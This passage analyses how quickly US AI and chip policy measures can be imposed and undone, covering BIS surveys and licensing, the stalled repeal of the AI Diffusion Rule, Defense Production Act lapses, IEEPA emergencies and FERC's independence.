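The Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires White House approval before an agency sends the same questions to ten or more people or companies. The frontier AI industry is so small that this limit matters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds. Writing to only nine of them may not avoid the requirement, because White House regulations presume that a questionnaire sent to all or most of an industry reaches at least ten. A subpoena to a single developer is quicker,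 because the act does not cover investigations of particular companies. BIS also keeps a general approval for its industrial surveys, so it can clear a new questionnaire without repeating the whole process. The riskiest shortcut is to use emergency approval without a convincing emergency, as cryptocurrency miners accused the Energy Information Administration of doing in 2024.

### How much staff and companies can handle

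A license requirement can take effect immediately, but licenses take longer to issue. BIS's regulations call for each application to be decided or referred to the president within 90 calendar days. The bureau has several hundred employees to handle goods ranging from AI chips to handcuffs, and as recently as 2025 it had one export control officer covering all of Southeast Asia. If applications arrive faster than the staff can review them, a policy of case-by-case review works as a temporary ban.

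The November chip rule requires licenses for many shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, and it gave data centers that already served Chinese companies 90 days to get one. BIS also allows itself 90 days to answer an application. An operator that took a week to apply could therefore reach the February deadline without an answer, even if BIS kept to its schedule.

Companies can usually stop doing something faster than they can start. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours in June because it could cut off everyone at once, whereas serving only Americans would have required a way to check nationality. BIS allowed for this difference in the AI Diffusion Rule by giving exporters about four months to prepare for most of the rule and a year for some provisions. Officials who want an immediate result may therefore choose a prohibition even where a narrower requirement would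 suit their purpose better.

### The end of Biden's AI order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and dozens of Biden's other actions in a single order on January 20, 2025. Three days later, in another order, he told officials to review what agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new administration's AI policy.

The revocation removed an instruction to the Commerce Department but did not change the department's powers. Commerce could still survey industry under section 705 of the DPA and Obama's 2012 delegation. It could legally have sent AI developers a new questionnaire the next day, although the new president did not want one.

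The quarterly reporting rule was easier to abandon because BIS had only proposed it. The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, and BIS did not finish answering the comments, revising the text and getting it through the White House in the 101 days before the inauguration. Because a proposed rule is not binding, the new administration had nothing to repeal and did not have to explain its decision. A future administration could reuse the text, though it would want new thresholds and probably a new round of comments.

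Finishing the rule would probably not have kept it in force for long. Trump's officials could have announced on their first day that they would not enforce it, then repealed it after 30 days of public comment. They might have had to defend their reasons in court, and a few quarterly reports might have arrived before the repeal took effect. BIS did finish the AI Diffusion Rule five days before Trump's inauguration, and that rule fared little better.

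### The slow repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule

On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to begin, Commerce said it had told its staff not to enforce the rule and would repeal and replace it. The department published two versions of the press release. In one it "announced" a rescission, and in the other, dated a day earlier, it "initiated" one.

The rule was still law, but the government had promised exporters it would not enforce it. Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, told a government advisory committee that June, "Either fix it or don't." Laird would have advised a company to follow the rule as published, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). This advice was cautious but reasonable, because the government generally has five years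 to seek civil penalties for an export violation. A later administration could in theory have pursued shipments made while the rule was not being enforced, though a company would have had a strong defense because it had relied on a public promise.

BIS came close to a formal repeal early in 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the bureau sent OIRA a final rule on February 26 under an agenda entry about rescinding parts of the Diffusion Rule, and withdrew it on March 13. Because the withdrawal left the Diffusion Rule in the regulations, BIS was still writing about non-enforcement in its guidance of May 31, 2026, a year after the press release.

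The repeal came in the November 2026 chip rule, 555 days after the announcement. Gayed gives the rule's Federal Register citation, and Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) reports that the new rule reversed the old one. Neither is a major source, but Morrison Foerster also describes BIS as restoring earlier license requirements for several groups of countries.

ECRA would have let BIS repeal the rule in a day, so legal procedure does not explain the delay. The bureau more likely waited because it wanted to keep part of the rule. The Diffusion Rule had absorbed the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China, as BIS explained in its May guidance. Deleting the rule could have removed that requirement, which the administration supported.

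#### Whether a promise not to enforce is itself a rule

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. Congress can then cancel a rule with a resolution, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, whether the act required the Commerce Department to submit its press release.

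GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision dated May 12, assesses two parts of the press release separately. GAO found that the planned repeal was not yet ready for review because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to complete it. But the instruction not to enforce the rule was final, applied to every exporter and changed what they had to do. GAO concluded that this instruction was itself a rule and that Commerce had to submit it.

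Commerce compared its policy to earlier decisions about how to use enforcement staff, such as the Justice Department's 2018 "zero-tolerance" policy on illegal border crossings. GAO answered that the border policy left people's legal duties unchanged, while Commerce was acting as if an entire rule no longer existed. Commerce had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which made it hard to describe the policy as an internal matter.

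GAO's reasoning is persuasive, but its opinion had little practical effect. The opinion does not bind Commerce, and the law firm Pillsbury noted that BIS had not submitted the press release or said whether it would. Congress could have passed a resolution against the policy, but Trump could have vetoed it.

The Congressional Review Act matters most when a new president and a friendly Congress take office together. The new Congress gets a new chance to cancel rules that agencies issued late in the previous Congress, usually from about August of the election year. Once a rule is cancelled, the agency cannot reissue it in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a law allowing it. Republicans could have used this procedure against the AI Diffusion Rule in early 2025 but did not, perhaps partly because the ban on similar rules could have hindered the replacement BIS was planning.

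Rules addressed to one named company are exempt from the act, so it probably does not cover a letter like the one to Anthropic, but it does cover general rules like the November chip rule. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, but they could not cancel that rule without the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### The Defense Production Act's expiry dates

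Congress used to renew the DPA for years at a time. The 2014 and 2019 renewals lasted five and six years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Since September 2025, the law has lapsed once and Congress has extended it three times:

- **September 30, 2025:** Most of the act expired.
- **November 12, 2025:** Trump signed a stopgap funding law that revived the act until January 30, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025) gives the date of signing. The lapse had lasted 43 days.
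- **December 18, 2025:** Trump signed the annual defense policy act, as Wilson (2025), in *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, reported. It extended the DPA to September 30, 2026.
- **September 2, 2026:** Trump signed another stopgap, which extended the DPA to December 11. GovCon Wire reported votes of 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House.

The large majorities voted to keep the government funded, so the votes are weak evidence of support for the DPA itself. But Congress has renewed the act's provisions at least 53 times since 1950. The Congressional Research Service counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the one in 2025 and a longer one from October 1990 to August 1991, and Congress revived the act after both. If a company refused to cooperate in the hope that the act would disappear, Congress would probably renew or revive it.

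#### What survives a lapse

Four sections of the Defense Production Act (DPA) never expire. They limit wage and price controls, protect companies from liability for obeying DPA orders, authorize voluntary agreements that shield companies from antitrust suits, and let the government review foreign investments. Because the voluntary agreements provision is permanent, AI developers could continue an approved safety agreement even if the rest of the DPA lapsed.

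Existing rated orders also remain binding. *Defense Production Act Lapse* (Ramish, Prince and Amorosi, 2025), by three lawyers at Haynes Boone, explains that the expiry clause preserves contracts and other obligations that companies entered into before the lapse. During a lapse, agencies cannot sign new rated contracts or add a rating to an ordinary one, but they can arguably still place new orders under an existing rated contract that lets them buy as needed. An agency with such a contract for cloud computing might be able to order more chips, while an agency without one would have to wait its turn.

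Agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders from fiscal 2018 through 2024, or about 980 a day. At that rate, a 43-day lapse covers

980 × 43 ≈ 42,000 orders.

Many of those could presumably have gone ahead under older contracts. The military also has some priority powers under other laws. The first President Bush relied on them to keep defense orders moving during the 1990–91 lapse, which included the Gulf War.

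The power to demand information is less secure. Section 705 grants it while the act is in effect and for two years afterward, but the expiry clause does not list section 705 among the sections that remain in force. The government could cite the two-year extension, and a company could reply that the extension had expired with the rest of section 705. If BIS had finished its quarterly reporting rule, this dispute might have come up quickly, because a report would have been due on October 15, 2025, during the lapse.

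#### What Congress has done since September

In July 2026 the House voted 216 to 212 to pass its version of the next defense policy bill, which would renew the DPA through 2031 (Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*). If the renewal became law, it would end the cycle of short extensions.

Congress could instead pass another stopgap. In September it extended the DPA for as long as the funding law lasted, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A* summary. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that the administration had suggested funding the government through March 31, while some Democrats preferred February. A DPA extension of the same length would expire within four months.

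On December 3 Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward combining the stopgap with the defense policy bill. Thune said the text might be ready that weekend, but negotiators had not reached a deal, Rosenberg and Rainey reported. The DPA could therefore be extended for five years or a few months, or it could lapse again.

### Renewing an emergency

An IEEPA emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice in the preceding 90 days and sends it to Congress. The notice is usually about a page long. Presidents rarely let an important emergency lapse. They have kept the first IEEPA emergency, over Iran, in force for more than four decades, and Obama, Trump and Biden all renewed the 2015 emergency over foreign cyberattacks.

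Export controls are the best example of how long emergency powers can support an ordinary licensing system, in this case 17 years. When the main export control statute expired in August 2001, President George W. Bush declared an emergency to keep the EAR in force. Presidents renewed the emergency every year until Congress passed ECRA in 2018.

Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto it. Trump did so in 2019, when both chambers voted to end an emergency at the Mexican border. A successor can end one much more easily, by signing an order or letting it expire on its anniversary. A BIS rule, by contrast, stays in force if nobody acts. An administration that wanted identity checks for cloud customers to continue under a successor who took no action would therefore prefer to base them on a permanent statute rather than an emergency. Ending an emergency does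 not cancel penalties for earlier violations, so companies would still have reason to comply in its final months.

### Whether FERC's independence still protects its rules

FERC's commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three of the five may belong to the same party. By statute, the president can remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but that protection now looks weaker. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (May 2025), the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of two other agencies with similar protection while their lawsuits continued. In September 2025 it let him remove Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, while her lawsuit continued, and agreed to reconsider *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that supports such protections.

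Presidents can also influence FERC without firing anyone. Willie Phillips, a Democratic commissioner, resigned in April 2025 after the White House asked him to leave. Two months earlier, Trump had ordered independent agencies to send their significant regulations to OIRA for review, as other agencies already did.

FERC's existing rules would keep much of their protection even if a president could dismiss commissioners at will. To replace a grid operator's terms on its own initiative, the commission must find, based on evidence, that the existing terms violate the Federal Power Act, set new ones and defend them in an appeals court. New commissioners would have to follow the same steps. Mass dismissals could delay a reversal, because FERC needs three members to act. It had too few for about six months in 2017 and could not decide major cases.

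Removal power would matter more for decisions that FERC has not yet made. The commissioners who rejected Rick Perry's coal and nuclear plan in 2018 were mostly appointed by Trump, and they might have voted differently if they had expected to lose their jobs. The same concern applies to the pending large-load proposals, on which the administration has made its wishes clear.

### Whether fast measures are easier to undo

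Some of the record suggests a tradeoff between acting quickly and making a lasting change. The letter to Anthropic took effect immediately but lasted only 18 days. FERC spent years developing its standard procedures for connecting large generators, adopted them in 2003, and still uses a revised version under the fourth president since then.

Other cases show the opposite. The Nvidia letter also took effect immediately, but BIS soon turned it into a general rule, and controls on advanced chips have lasted more than four years under presidents of both parties. The cloud identification proposal moved slowly and never became binding. The AI Diffusion Rule went through a formal process and gave companies months to prepare, but a press release was enough to disable it.

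The law explains part of this pattern. An agency that can adopt a rule without public comment can usually repeal it the same way, so ECRA's exemption lets BIS both adopt and repeal rules quickly, while FERC's requirements slow both steps. These procedures set only the minimum time for a reversal. A successor may not want to reverse a rule, or may leave it in place without enforcing it.

Political support seems to explain more about which measures last. Both parties have wanted to keep advanced chips from China, so those controls survived a change of president, although the Trump administration has relaxed some of them. The parties had no such agreement on reporting by American developers. Officials who want a measure to last might therefore do better to start with a quick, narrow order that the other party can accept, and turn it into a rule while it still has support. But the Nvidia letter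 is only one case, and officials may have chosen to send it because the policy was already popular.

### What a repeal leaves behind

Revoking an order does not erase the information collected under it. The revocation of Biden's order did not require Commerce to destroy developers' answers to its 2024 survey, and federal records law generally stops agencies from discarding files at will. A later administration could consult the answers under the same confidentiality rules. Training plans go out of date within months, but the location of a large data center is useful for years. The EIA agreed to destroy cryptocurrency miners' answers as part of a lawsuit settlement, and companies cannot count on getting the same terms.

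The terms on which a data center gets electricity can also outlast the policy behind them. Once FERC accepts a tariff, the utility must follow it until FERC approves a change, and FERC generally cannot alter past rates. A data center's connection agreement may require meters or remote disconnection equipment for the life of the site. To remove these requirements, a new administration would have to change the tariff and deal with existing contracts after the equipment had already been installed.

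After an order ends, companies may keep the systems they built to comply with it. Anthropic developed its new classifier to get Fable back online, and the classifier is still useful now that Commerce has lifted the restrictions. A cloud provider that had already learned to verify its customers' nationality could obey the next order against foreign users faster and with less disruption, which might make officials more willing to issue one.

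Financial damage can also last after a restriction is eased. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China, and the company took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory and supply orders it could no longer use. Officials agreed to license the sales about three months later.

Loosening a control can be harder to reverse than imposing one. If BIS licenses the export of 100,000 chips and a later administration disagrees, the bureau can refuse further shipments, but it cannot bring back the chips already exported, which can be used to train models for years. It also cannot recall model weights once someone abroad has a copy.
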